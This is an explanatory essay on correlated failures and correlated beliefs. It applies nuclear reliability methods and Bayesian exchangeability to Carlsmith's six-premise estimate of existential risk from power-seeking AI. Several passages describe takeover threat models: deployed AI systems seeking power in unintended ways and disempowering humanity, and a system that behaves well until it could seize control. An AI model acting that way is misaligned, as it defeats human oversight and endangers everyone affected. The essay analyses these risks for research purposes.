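# Dependence between failures and dependence between beliefs: applying reliability lessons to AI risk arguments

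## How AI risk arguments are built as chains of premises

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future would both qualify. No such event has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequency. People who want an estimate instead usually divide the argument into premises, judge how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true, and multiply these probabilities. An argument of this kind is a premise chain, and its conclusion requires all of its premises to be true.

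Engineers and bankers also multiply probabilities, and some have got badly wrong answers because they treated failures as independent when the failures shared a cause. Critics of premise chains often cite these errors. A specific chain with numbers makes it easier to judge whether the errors are relevant to AI.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, presents a leading version of the argument. It concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it models the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.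 Carlsmith worries that because power helps with many different objectives, a system with faulty objectives may seek power in ways its developers never intended.

All six premises concern the period up to 2070. The last column multiplies the figures as they come.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
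| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
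| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. The figures are his judgements. The 65% on premise 1 reflects his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He gives premise 2 80% because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the work without any strategic planner among them. On premise 3, he expects full control over a system's objectives to be very hard, but he also expects testing to expose many problems before deployment, and liability and regulation to deter companies from using systems they cannot vouch for. His doubts about premise 4 come largely from warning shots, smaller accidents that would give people time to react. On premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of ending human control. He admits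 that he has not thought very much about premise 6.

Carlsmith also asks readers to treat all of this as very tentative. When he used low-end and high-end guesses for the same six premises, the total ranged from roughly 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note to the report that raised his total to above 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. More recently, Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. This claim is broader than the earlier one because it has no 2070 deadline and isn't tied to the six premises.

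Others have assigned probabilities to the same six premises and reached very different results from Carlsmith's. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reported estimates from superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, whom the company Good Judgment had recruited. Their medians were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These were higher than Carlsmith's own estimates for the first three premises and much lower for the last three, especially for whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into total disempowerment. The six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but when asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the group gave 1%.

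Part of that fivefold gap may come from how the estimates were aggregated, since the product of several medians need not equal the median of the individual products. Long chains may also lead people to answers that are too low, though this is disputed.

### The chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. By definition it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Turn the definition round and you get P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Add a third claim, repeat the step, and the result is the chain rule:

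P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The rule holds exactly for any number of premises, whether they are independent or all true or false together, because each factor is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true.

Only independence guarantees that multiplying unconditional probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), gives the probability that all three claims are true. Two claims are independent if the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the other, so that P(B|A) = P(B). For example, a coin landing heads in Oslo doesn't affect how a coin lands in Lima. Two claims are positively dependent if the truth of one makes the other more likely, so that P(B|A) > P(B). For example, if one house on a street has lost power, the house next door has probably lost it too. When two claims are positively dependent, multiplying their unconditional probabilities underestimates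 the probability that both are true.

Carlsmith's own figures contain a small example of dependence between premises. In an appendix, he tries a shorter version of the argument that omits the premise about incentives, and he gives premise 3 a 35% chance instead of 40%. He thinks misaligned systems are less likely to look worth deploying if nobody has a strong reason to build APS systems. Given premise 1, he puts strong incentives at 80%. If premise 3 has a 40% chance with strong incentives and a 35% chance overall, its chance without them must be 15%, a figure he never states, because 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. The numbers are rough, but learning that incentives are weak would clearly lower his probability for premise 3, by more than half on these figures.

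Here, using an unconditional probability in place of a conditional one would make little difference. Replacing 40% with 35% in the long chain lowers the answer from 5.1% to 4.5%. The same mistake matters much more further down the chain. An unconditional estimate of the chance that misaligned AI will disempower humanity by 2070 already includes the doubt about premise 1, because this could hardly happen unless APS systems exist. Multiplying that estimate by 65% counts the doubt twice. In the extreme case, where each premise can be true only if all the earlier ones are, the unconditional probabilities are the figures in the last column of the table. Their product is about one in 38,000, while the correct answer, on the same beliefs, is still 5.1%.

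*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) restates Carlsmith's six premises in a short labelled form and treats them as unconditional claims, while noting that Carlsmith conditions each premise on the ones before it. The change does no harm there, because Thorstad disputes the thesis that agents with many different goals will seek power, not the multiplication. But a reader who gave each of Thorstad's six premises an unconditional probability and multiplied them would be making a different calculation from Carlsmith's, which uses conditional probabilities.

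Carlsmith's formula uses conditional probabilities, so it does not assume that the premises are independent, and critics who say it does have misread it. Carlsmith himself raises a better objection, which is that people may find these probabilities hard to estimate. To estimate the probability of premise 4, a person has to imagine having learned that premises 1 to 3 are true, and then ask what else they would believe. If they do this half-heartedly, each conditional probability stays too close to the unconditional one, and the result understates how correlated the premises are. The formula is still exact in that case, but the estimates put into it are wrong.

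### More than one route

The product of a chain is the probability that every premise is true. This can differ from the probability of catastrophe, which could happen even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls his product a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, and says he would add a percentage point or two for the scenarios he left out.

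Other authors write the extra routes into the formula. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) the probability of doom, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment, is the sum of two chains:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives and p₂ the probability that it then takes over. In the first chain, the AI that takes over is misaligned (p₃). In the second, it is well aligned but does not accept correction (p₄). The two routes cannot both happen, so their probabilities add. *We made a map of the doom debate*, an interactive tree of AI scenarios, has many more branches. Most nodes show two figures: the probability that a given kind of world comes about and ends in catastrophe, and the same probability given that the world is already on that branch. Applying the chain rule correctly requires keeping these figures separate.

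*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) instead lists the ways in which humanity might survive. Doom requires all of them to fail, so its probability is the product of the probability that the first fails, the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on. Leaving out a route to survival makes this estimate of doom too high, whereas leaving out a route to catastrophe makes Carlsmith's figure too low. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a non-academic introduction for people choosing careers, also argues in steps, splitting the case into five core claims.

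### Numbers with a count and numbers without one

The 40% on premise 3 is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. An editor who is 70% sure that a minister will resign by Friday has a credence of 0.7. *Interpretations of probability* (Hájek, 2002) surveys this and other philosophical accounts of what probability is. A frequency is the share of trials in which something happens. A valve that sticks 12 times in 10,000 tests has a failure frequency of 0.12%.

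The chain rule holds for both probabilities of failure and degrees of belief, but they differ in what a person can do when a number is in doubt. Two engineers who disagree about how often a valve sticks can test it another 10,000 times. They can also measure the dependence between two valves by testing them side by side and comparing how often both stick with what independence predicts.

Premise 3 will turn out true or false only once, so Carlsmith's 40% and Lifland's 75% are credences rather than observed frequencies. The conditional figures are credences too, because nobody can look up how often premise 5 held in cases where premise 4 did. The nearest substitute is the forecaster's track record. One can collect all the occasions on which a person said "40%" and check whether about four in ten came true, but those forecasts answer other questions, mostly short-range ones. Carlsmith gave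 this as one of his reasons for not moving far towards the superforecasters, whose record on long-range questions is less proven.

### Why critics turn to engineering and finance

Engineers use the same kind of calculation to estimate the risk of an accident. Suppose a plant has two safety valves, and an accident requires both to stick. If each sticks once in 1,000 demands and the engineer assumes independence, the calculated chance that both stick is one in a million. But suppose that in tests, the second valve stuck one time in 20 when the first did, perhaps because the same technician had greased both. The true figure is then one in 20,000, which is fifty times higher. A lender can make the same mistake by multiplying the small default probabilities of many borrowers, who then default together in a recession. Carlsmith's catastrophe also requires several things to go wrong together, so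 a critic has some reason to be suspicious of the 5% that comes from multiplying his six probabilities.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe AI risk using terms from reliability engineering, such as failure modes and barriers. They note that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. But they don't assign the calibrated scores that engineers use for how often a failure occurs and how easily people would detect it, and they don't give a probability of extinction.

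The correction in the valve example, from one in a million to one in 20,000, came from a log of counted failures. No such log exists for the step from a trillion-dollar disaster to the disempowerment of humanity, and neither the superforecasters' 5% nor Lifland's 80% has been ruled out. It is unclear whether a lesson learned by counting failures applies to propositions that have no such count.

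## Two reasons why separate events can depend on each other

Two events can depend on each other because they are linked in the world or only in someone's beliefs. They are linked in the world when one causes the other or a third event causes both, as when one technician greases two safety valves badly. This kind of link shows up in any long record of trials, so it produces frequency-based dependence. The link is only in someone's beliefs when the person assigning the probabilities doesn't know a fact that bears on both events. This missing fact, called a shared unknown, produces belief-based dependence.

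### Links in the world

The probabilities of two separate events are not enough to work out how often both happen. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, take two events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. The probability that both happen is 0.0638 if they are independent, 0.22 if the rarer one never happens without the other, and zero if they cannot happen together. An analyst has to know how the events come about to choose between these figures. Ferson and colleagues list physical causes that can disable several components at once, including vibration, humidity, flooding, fire and a shared manufacturing history. They also complain that analysts who know dependence matters sometimes ignore it because they have no data on it.

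The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets out a general principle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed for inferring such causes. Suppose two events occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and neither causes the other. Then, according to Reichenbach, they have a common cause, and they become independent once you know whether that cause occurred. For example, a drop in air pressure causes both a barometer's fall and the storm that follows, though the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Philosophers dispute whether the principle always holds, and entangled particles in quantum physics are a much-discussed exception.

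Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant. On one night in ten the food is bad, and each of them falls seriously ill with probability 0.8. On all other nights the probability is 0.1. Each actor is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9%, of nights. In fact, both are ill on 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 7.3%, of nights. A manager who recorded their illnesses for a few years would find this dependence by counting, even without suspecting the food.

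### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a bent coin lands heads with a chance of either 0.2 or 0.8, and you think the two equally likely. The tosses do not influence each other. Two heads in a row have a probability of 0.04 if the chance is 0.2, and 0.64 if it is 0.8. Since you give each possibility a credence of one half, your credence in two heads should be 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34. This is higher than the 0.25 you would get by squaring your credence of 0.5 in heads on the next toss.

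The chain rule gives the same number. If the first toss lands heads, your credence that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 80%. Your credence in a second head is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and multiplying this by your initial credence of 0.5 in a first head gives 0.34. The error from assuming independence grows quickly with the number of tosses. For ten heads in a row, independence gives about 0.1%, while the correct credence is 5.4%, or 55 times as high.

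The first toss changed what you know about the coin without affecting the second toss. Fortini and Petrone (2024) explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that, in random sampling generally, observations are dependent in a person's probabilities because each one carries information about the others. Treating them as independent would mean learning nothing from them. Someone who insists on 0.25 would have to give the next toss a 50% chance of heads even after a hundred heads in a row. Nuclear engineers meet the same kind of dependence when they estimate the failure rates of several components from one set of data.

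The bend influences every toss, so one might call it a common cause of both heads, just as bad food is a common cause of both illnesses. But the bend never changes, so in a long record of this coin's tosses, heads are no more frequent after heads than after tails. The food changes from night to night, which is why the diary shows the actors falling ill together.

Suppose instead that a machine holds two coins, one that lands heads with a chance of 0.2 and one with a chance of 0.8. In each round it picks one at random and tosses it twice. The probability of two heads in a round is 0.34, by the same arithmetic as before, and over thousands of rounds about 34% will produce two heads. If you toss the single bent coin in pairs thousands of times, either about 4% or about 64% of the pairs will be two heads, depending on which coin you have. For that coin, the 34% only reflects your uncertainty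 about which one it is.

### A formula and a test

The covariance of two events is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities. It is zero if they are independent and positive if they are positively dependent. If Z stands for the shared unknown, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(A, B) = E[Cov(A, B | Z)] + Cov(P(A | Z), P(B | Z))

The first term, the frequency-based dependence, is the covariance between A and B that remains once Z is known, averaged over the values Z might have. The second term, the belief-based dependence, is the covariance of the two conditional probabilities. It measures how much the probabilities of A and B rise and fall together as Z varies.

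For the bent coin, Z is the bias. Once you know the bias, the tosses are independent, so the frequency-based part is zero. The chance of heads is either 0.3 below or 0.3 above its average of 0.5, and is the same on both tosses, so the belief-based part is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Adding this to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 gives a 0.34 chance of two heads.

The formula suggests that you can tell the two kinds of dependence apart by asking whether the events would still be dependent if you knew the value of the unknown. Tosses of the bent coin would become independent, but the machine's two tosses in a round tend to match even though you already know everything about how it works.

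The test only works if you fix something that has the same value on every trial. Fixing a shock that varies from trial to trial removes the frequency-based dependence too, so you can no longer tell the two kinds of dependence apart. For example, if you could see which coin the machine had picked in each round, the two tosses in that round would also be independent, and so would the actors' illnesses if you inspected the food every night.

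Both kinds of dependence are often present. Suppose the troupe moves to a new region, and the manager thinks it equally likely that the food there is never bad and that it is bad one night in five. The probability of bad food tonight is still 10%, and the probability that both actors fall ill is still 7.3%. But part of the dependence now comes from the manager's ignorance of how often the food is bad.

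| Case | Lasting fact that is unknown | Frequency-based part | Belief-based part | Total covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8 | The bias | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Machine that picks a coin each round | None | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Troupe, food bad on one night in ten | None | 0.0441 | 0 | 0.0441 |
| Troupe in the new region | How often the food is bad | 0.0392 | 0.0049 | 0.0441 |

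The manager's probabilities for tonight are the same in both troupe cases. But after a long season in the new region, the manager will know how often the food is bad. The belief-based 0.0049 will disappear, and the frequency-based part will move to its true value, which is zero if the food is always good and 0.0784 if it is not. So more evidence can increase the dependence in the manager's probabilities.

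We can't observe a one-time event repeatedly under different conditions, so we test for dependence by asking what someone would believe if they knew the conditions. *Statistical Dependence through Common Risk Factors* (van Dorp, 2003) proposes such a question for project planners. If an expert says that the length of a task could vary over a range of 10 days, the planner asks how wide the range would be if the expert knew the weather. An answer of 5 days means that the weather accounts for half of the uncertainty. In an example with 18 activities, adding mild dependence between their durations barely changed the average completion time but nearly doubled the standard deviation.

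We can ask a similar question about credences in the premises of an AI risk argument. If you knew exactly how hard it is to make advanced AI pursue what its developers intend, would learning that one premise is true still change your credence in another? If so, the remaining dependence might come from a causal link between the premises or from a second unknown that nobody has named. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two events with two common causes generally stay correlated when you fix only one of those causes, and the same goes for unknowns.

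### De Finetti's theorem

The bent coin example assumes a hidden chance of heads, but the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a person's beliefs about a series of events can imply such a chance. Suppose you think the probability of a series of tosses depends only on the number of heads and not their order, so that heads-heads-tails is as probable as tails-heads-heads. Your beliefs about the tosses are then exchangeable. De Finetti proved that if this holds however long the series becomes, your credences are the same as those of someone who thinks the tosses are independent, with a fixed but unknown chance of heads. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (2018) describes such an exchangeable series as a mixture of independent ones.

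Fortini and Petrone use an urn of balls in two colours to explain what the theorem does and doesn't imply. The urn's contents are fixed, but a person who doesn't know them has credences about the draws that look as if somebody had first chosen the contents at random. The bent coin and the machine likewise have the same mathematics for one pair of tosses, but only the machine actually makes a random choice.

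Within an exchangeable series, all the dependence between events can be attributed to uncertainty about one chance, and this uncertainty shrinks as results come in. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) notes that, under mild conditions, beliefs about the chance increasingly concentrate around the observed frequency. After only ten tosses of the bent coin, seven of them heads, your credence that it favours heads should be 99.6%, and the covariance between the next two tosses falls from 0.09 to about 0.001.

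*Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023) stresses that the theorem requires a series that could continue forever. If a bag holds one white ball and one black ball and both are drawn, the two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But a white ball on the first draw rules out a white ball on the second. Uncertainty about a single fixed chance could not produce this negative dependence. For two tosses of the same coin, the belief-based part of the covariance is the variance of the unknown chance, which cannot be negative.

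Carlsmith's premises are even further from the theorem's conditions. They are different propositions in a fixed order, and "there are strong incentives to build these systems" is not interchangeable with "power-seeking disempowers nearly all of humanity". De Finetti also studied partial exchangeability, which applies to events that are alike in some respects but not interchangeable, and *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) reports that he saw this as a kind of reasoning by analogy. But partial exchangeability still requires repeated events of each type. Anyone who thinks that a shared unknown links the premises of an AI argument therefore has to identify it and argue that it bears on more than one of them.

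### Randomness or ignorance?

Risk analysts call uncertainty due to chance aleatory and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge epistemic. Several people have questioned whether there is a firm line between the two, so frequency-based dependence may not always come from chance, or belief-based dependence from lack of knowledge.

De Finetti thought that all probability was belief. He wrote "Probability does not exist" in capital letters in the preface to his *Theory of Probability*, and he compared the belief in objective probability to the belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches (quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability does not exist part III*). Costa (2026) explains in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* that de Finetti took probability to consist of coherent degrees of belief rather than to be a property of objects, like mass.

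The statistician David Spiegelhalter takes a similar view in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*. He accepts that something close to objective chance exists in a few settings, such as roulette wheels, lottery balls and the inheritance of genes, but not in risk analysis. To demonstrate, he asks people for the probability that a coin will land heads, and they answer 50–50. He then flips the coin, looks at it, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate and give the same answer, although nothing random is left and they are uncertain only because they haven't seen the coin.

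If de Finetti was right, the 34% is a belief for the machine as well as for the bent coin. The two cases still differ, and we can describe the difference purely in terms of belief. Someone who knows how the machine works is almost certain that about 34% of a long record of rounds will be two heads, while someone with the bent coin is almost certain that the share in a long record of pairs will not be about 34%.

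Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, raise a more practical difficulty. They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends on the modeller's options. Uncertainty about which coin the machine picks is aleatory if the lid is opaque, but it becomes epistemic if someone drills a peephole, even though the mechanism hasn't changed.

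Some engineers distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty more strictly. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer. Their example of wind on a building shows that the two are hard to separate in practice. The wind is random, but engineers know its statistics only from limited historical records, so their model of the randomness partly reflects their own ignorance.

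Machine-learning researchers disagree about the labels too. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, gives the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some researchers call the remaining error irreducible because no straight line would fit better, and others call it reducible because a curve would. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends dropping the two categories and asking how further data would affect a particular decision.

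The answer to that question follows from the probabilities, so it doesn't depend on whether a modeller calls the uncertainty aleatory or epistemic. After a thousand tosses of the bent coin, the next two tosses are almost independent, but after a thousand rounds of the machine, the dependence is still 0.09. Looking through the peephole removes the dependence for that round only. If two people expect different things from the same evidence, they disagree about the coin or the machine, not just about terminology.

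*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small mathematical example to prove that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a way of gathering data. The example works like a hidden switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The switch controls a light in one room and has no effect on anything in a second room. Someone who watches only the second room will never learn whether the switch is on, however long they watch, but they could find out by looking once into the first.

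Learning the value of a shared unknown removes the dependence it caused, but other evidence can make previously independent beliefs dependent. In another of Young's examples, two fair coins have landed and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the report, seeing one coin gives you no information about the other, but once you know whether they match, you can work out one from the other.

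### What is at stake in a decision

Some nuclear safety analysts think that ambiguity about the labels is unimportant as long as it doesn't affect decisions. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States set out to examine this view. Mistaking one kind of dependence for another, or missing it altogether, can affect decisions. Bier and Lin (2013), in *On the Treatment of Uncertainty and Variability in Making Decisions About Risk*, argue that ignorance can make the risks to different people, or at different facilities, dependent on each other. They think this matters both for judging whether one technology is acceptably safe and for comparing technologies.

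Suppose a country has a hundred plants, each with a 1% probability of a serious accident. If the 1% is a well-established frequency and the plants are independent, the probability of five or more accidents is about 0.3%. Now suppose instead that the plants share a design, which experts think has a 10% chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each plant has a 10% probability of an accident; otherwise, the probability is zero. Each plant's overall probability is still 1%, and the expected number of accidents is still one. But the probability of five or more is now almost 10%, so a regulator might reasonably accept the first situation and reject the second.

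In a comparison, a shared unknown can make the choice easier. Suppose two factories near equally large towns release the same chemical, whose toxicity is unknown, and one releases twice as much as the other. As long as more of the chemical does more harm, the factory that releases less is safer. An analyst who treated the toxicity as a separate unknown for each factory would wrongly find some chance that the factory releasing less was more dangerous. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cites Bier and Lin for a related point, that research before deciding may be worth the delay when ignorance makes the decision hard.

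A LessWrong post, *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty in quantifying AI-Xrisk*, applies the distinction to AI. Its author had earlier argued that if running a certain AI system for one month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, running it for five years has a 95% chance, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. This calculation treats the 60 months as independent. But the 5% might instead be the author's credence that the system would destroy the world at once, with the other 95% being the credence that it is completely safe. The risk over five years would then still be 5%.

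Positive dependence between two events makes it more likely that both happen and less likely that at least one does. With the bent coin, it raises the credence in two heads and lowers the credence in at least one head in two tosses to 66%, compared with 75% under independence. A premise chain needs all of its premises to be true, so a shared unknown that pushes them all in the same direction raises the probability of the chain's conclusion.

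Commenters on the post objected that the argument works even if the 5% doesn't represent ignorance. If a truly random event settled the system's values when someone switched it on, the risk would still be 5% however long it ran, because every month would share the result of that event. They were right that the calculation depends on whether the months are independent.

In the author's two-possibility model, a single day without disaster would show that the system is safe. The author does not believe this of advanced AI, which might behave well until it could take control. If a dangerous system would behave exactly like a safe one in the early months, good behavior in those months is no evidence of safety, just as watching the room that the switch does not control gives no evidence about the switch. The credence in danger should then stay at 5%.

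## Nuclear equipment: failures with a shared cause and failure rates known from the same data

Nuclear safety engineers use a different name and calculation for each kind of dependence. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each will occur, and add up the estimates. Reactors have backup units for most safety functions, so many of these combinations consist of two or more similar valves or pumps failing at once.

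Suppose a cooling system has two valves on parallel pipes, and either can supply enough water, so the system fails only if both stick shut. As in the earlier example, each valve sticks once in 1,000 demands, and both stick once in a million if their failures are independent.

### Failures with a shared cause

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components as the direct result of one shared cause, such as a flood. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which divides each valve's failures into two parts. A fraction β strikes all the redundant units together, and the rest strike each unit independently. If q is the probability that a given valve sticks, then

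P(both stick) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 100 in a million and the second is 0.8 in a million. The total is about 100 times the figure for independent valves, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes. Halving the independent failures would lower the total only from 100.8 to 100.2 in a million. A third identical valve would hardly help either, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit.

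A β of 0.1 is a round number, and high for average equipment. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses American operating experience from 1997 to 2015 to estimate that about 2% of failure events in a pair of units disable both. The figure for 1991 to 2005 was 4%. An event that disables both valves counts as a failure of each, so 2% of events corresponds to about 4% of one valve's failures. With a β of 0.04, our two valves would both stick about 41 times in a million demands. The share is much higher for some equipment. When extreme environmental conditions clog the travelling screens that keep debris out of a plant's water intake, about 15% of events disable both screens of a pair.

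Ma and Kvarfordt also estimate that only 0.5% of failure events in a group of three disable all three units, so assuming that a shared cause always disables every unit is too pessimistic for larger groups. American analysts mostly use more detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, which has a separate parameter for each number of units that fail together.

Earthquakes are a harder case because they shake the whole plant at once. Analysts calculate the probability of failure separately for each size of earthquake, but even at a given size, the failures of two pumps may be dependent, for example because the pumps have the same mountings. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)*, found no satisfactory method in widespread use for this remaining dependence. By convention, analysts assumed that identical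 components side by side would all fail together, and that different or distant components would fail independently. The first assumption sometimes overestimates the risk, and the second sometimes underestimates it. Budnitz and colleagues recommend identifying which of the factors that affect components' resistance to shaking are shared between them.

### Counting common-cause failures

Common-cause failures are rare, and a single country's records often contain too few to estimate their frequency. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database that pools the records of nine countries, which operate about 48% of the world's nuclear power units. The database measures experience in group-years, where one group-year is a year's observation of a set of similar components that do the same job in the same system of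 one plant.

| Equipment | Events | Complete failures | Group-years | Group-years per complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 2,197 | 173 | 209,430 | 1,211 |
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 7,259 | 202 |
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 | 838 |
| Motor-operated valves | 200 | 10 | 32,497 | 3,250 |
| Digital control equipment | 10 | 5 | 59 | 12 |

A complete failure means that every redundant component in the group failed at the same time. In another 267 events, at least two components, but not all of them, failed completely. The remaining events, about 80% of the total, are milder, because the database also includes cases where a shared cause degraded several components without making them fail.

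A group of components has about one event of any kind per century, but rates vary widely between component types. Diesel generators have complete failures 16 times as often as motor-operated valves, so an analyst who used one type's rate for the other would make a serious error.

There is much less data on digital control equipment. Its complete failures occur about 100 times as often per group-year as the average for all types, but that rate is based on only five events. Even if the five are a fair sample, the true rate could easily be a third of the observed rate or twice it. Chatri and colleagues say that the countries intend to concentrate on qualitative lessons from these events. The database also contains nine events in which one cause affected different types of component, but it records no group-years for them, so nobody can calculate a rate. The counts needed to calculate a rate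 can therefore be missing even in the nuclear industry, as they are for the premises of an AI risk argument.

### Failure rates known from the same data

Now suppose the two valves have no shared causes of failure. Different people maintain them, and nothing that happens to one affects the other. Their failures can still be dependent in an engineer's beliefs if the engineer doesn't know q exactly and has estimated it for both valves from the same records. If those records make one valve look more reliable than it is, they make the other look too reliable as well.

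Engineers call this state-of-knowledge correlation, and it links the two valves in the same way as two tosses of the bent coin.

For any given value of q, the probability that both valves stick is q². Since the engineer is unsure of q, the right figure is the mean of q² over all the values q might have:

E(q²) = E(q)² + Var(q)

As with the coin, the variance of q is the belief-based part of the covariance. If q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002, its mean is 0.001, but the mean of q² is two in a million rather than the one in a million given by squaring the mean. The higher value of q raises the mean of the squares by more than the lower value reduces it.

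Engineers often describe their uncertainty about a failure probability q with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of q follows a bell curve. They express the distribution's width as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. With a mean of 0.001 and an error factor of 10, the median is about 0.0004 and the 95th percentile about 0.004. The logarithm of q then has a standard deviation σ of ln 10 / 1.645, or 1.40, and the mean of q² is exp(σ²), or 7.1, times the square of the mean. So the probability that both valves stick is about seven in a million, even with no physical link between them.

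| What the engineer assumes | Calculation | Chance that both stick, per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| q is known and failures are independent | 0.001² | 1 |
| q is known and β = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² | 101 |
| q has an error factor of 10 and β = 0 | 7.1 × 0.001² | 7 |
| q has an error factor of 10 and β = 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9² × 7.1 × 0.001² | 106 |

Different actions reduce the two effects. If engineers tested the valves until they were sure that q was 0.001, the seven in a million would fall to one in a million, but the 101 in a million would not change. Having a different technician maintain each valve might lower β, but it would not make the engineers any more certain of q.

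Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, work through a similar pair of motor-operated valves. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000, so the probability that both fail is 2.3 in a million if they are treated as independent. Allowing for the shared uncertainty raises this to 6 in a million, 2.7 times as much. Ignoring the correlation also makes the result look far more certain than it is, because it understates the variance of the system's failure probability by a factor of about 50.

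The effect grows quickly with the number of components. For three valves with an error factor of 10, the mean of q³ is 357 times the cube of the mean of q. Ignoring this can also cause important combinations of failures to be left out of the plant model. There are so many combinations that the software usually discards the rarest, for instance those expected less than once in a billion years. Suppose that once every two years the plant needs at least one of the three valves to work. Under independence, all three would fail together once in two billion years, so the software would discard the combination. Including the shared uncertainty raises the frequency to about 180 per billion years, so the combination should have stayed in the model.

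### What the standard and the guidance require

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish the American standard for these assessments. It has three capability categories, each with stricter requirements than the one before. In the second category, analysts must account for state-of-knowledge correlation in the average frequency of core damage when the correlation is significant. In the third, they must always include it and calculate the average by carrying the full uncertainty about each input through the model. They must also reflect the correlation in the uncertainty range they report.

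NUREG-1855, which Drouin and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tells analysts in every category to check whether the correlation matters in the accident sequences that contribute most to the risk. If it does, analysts in the first category must meet the requirements of the second. The guidance adds that including the correlation is often easier than showing that it is unimportant.

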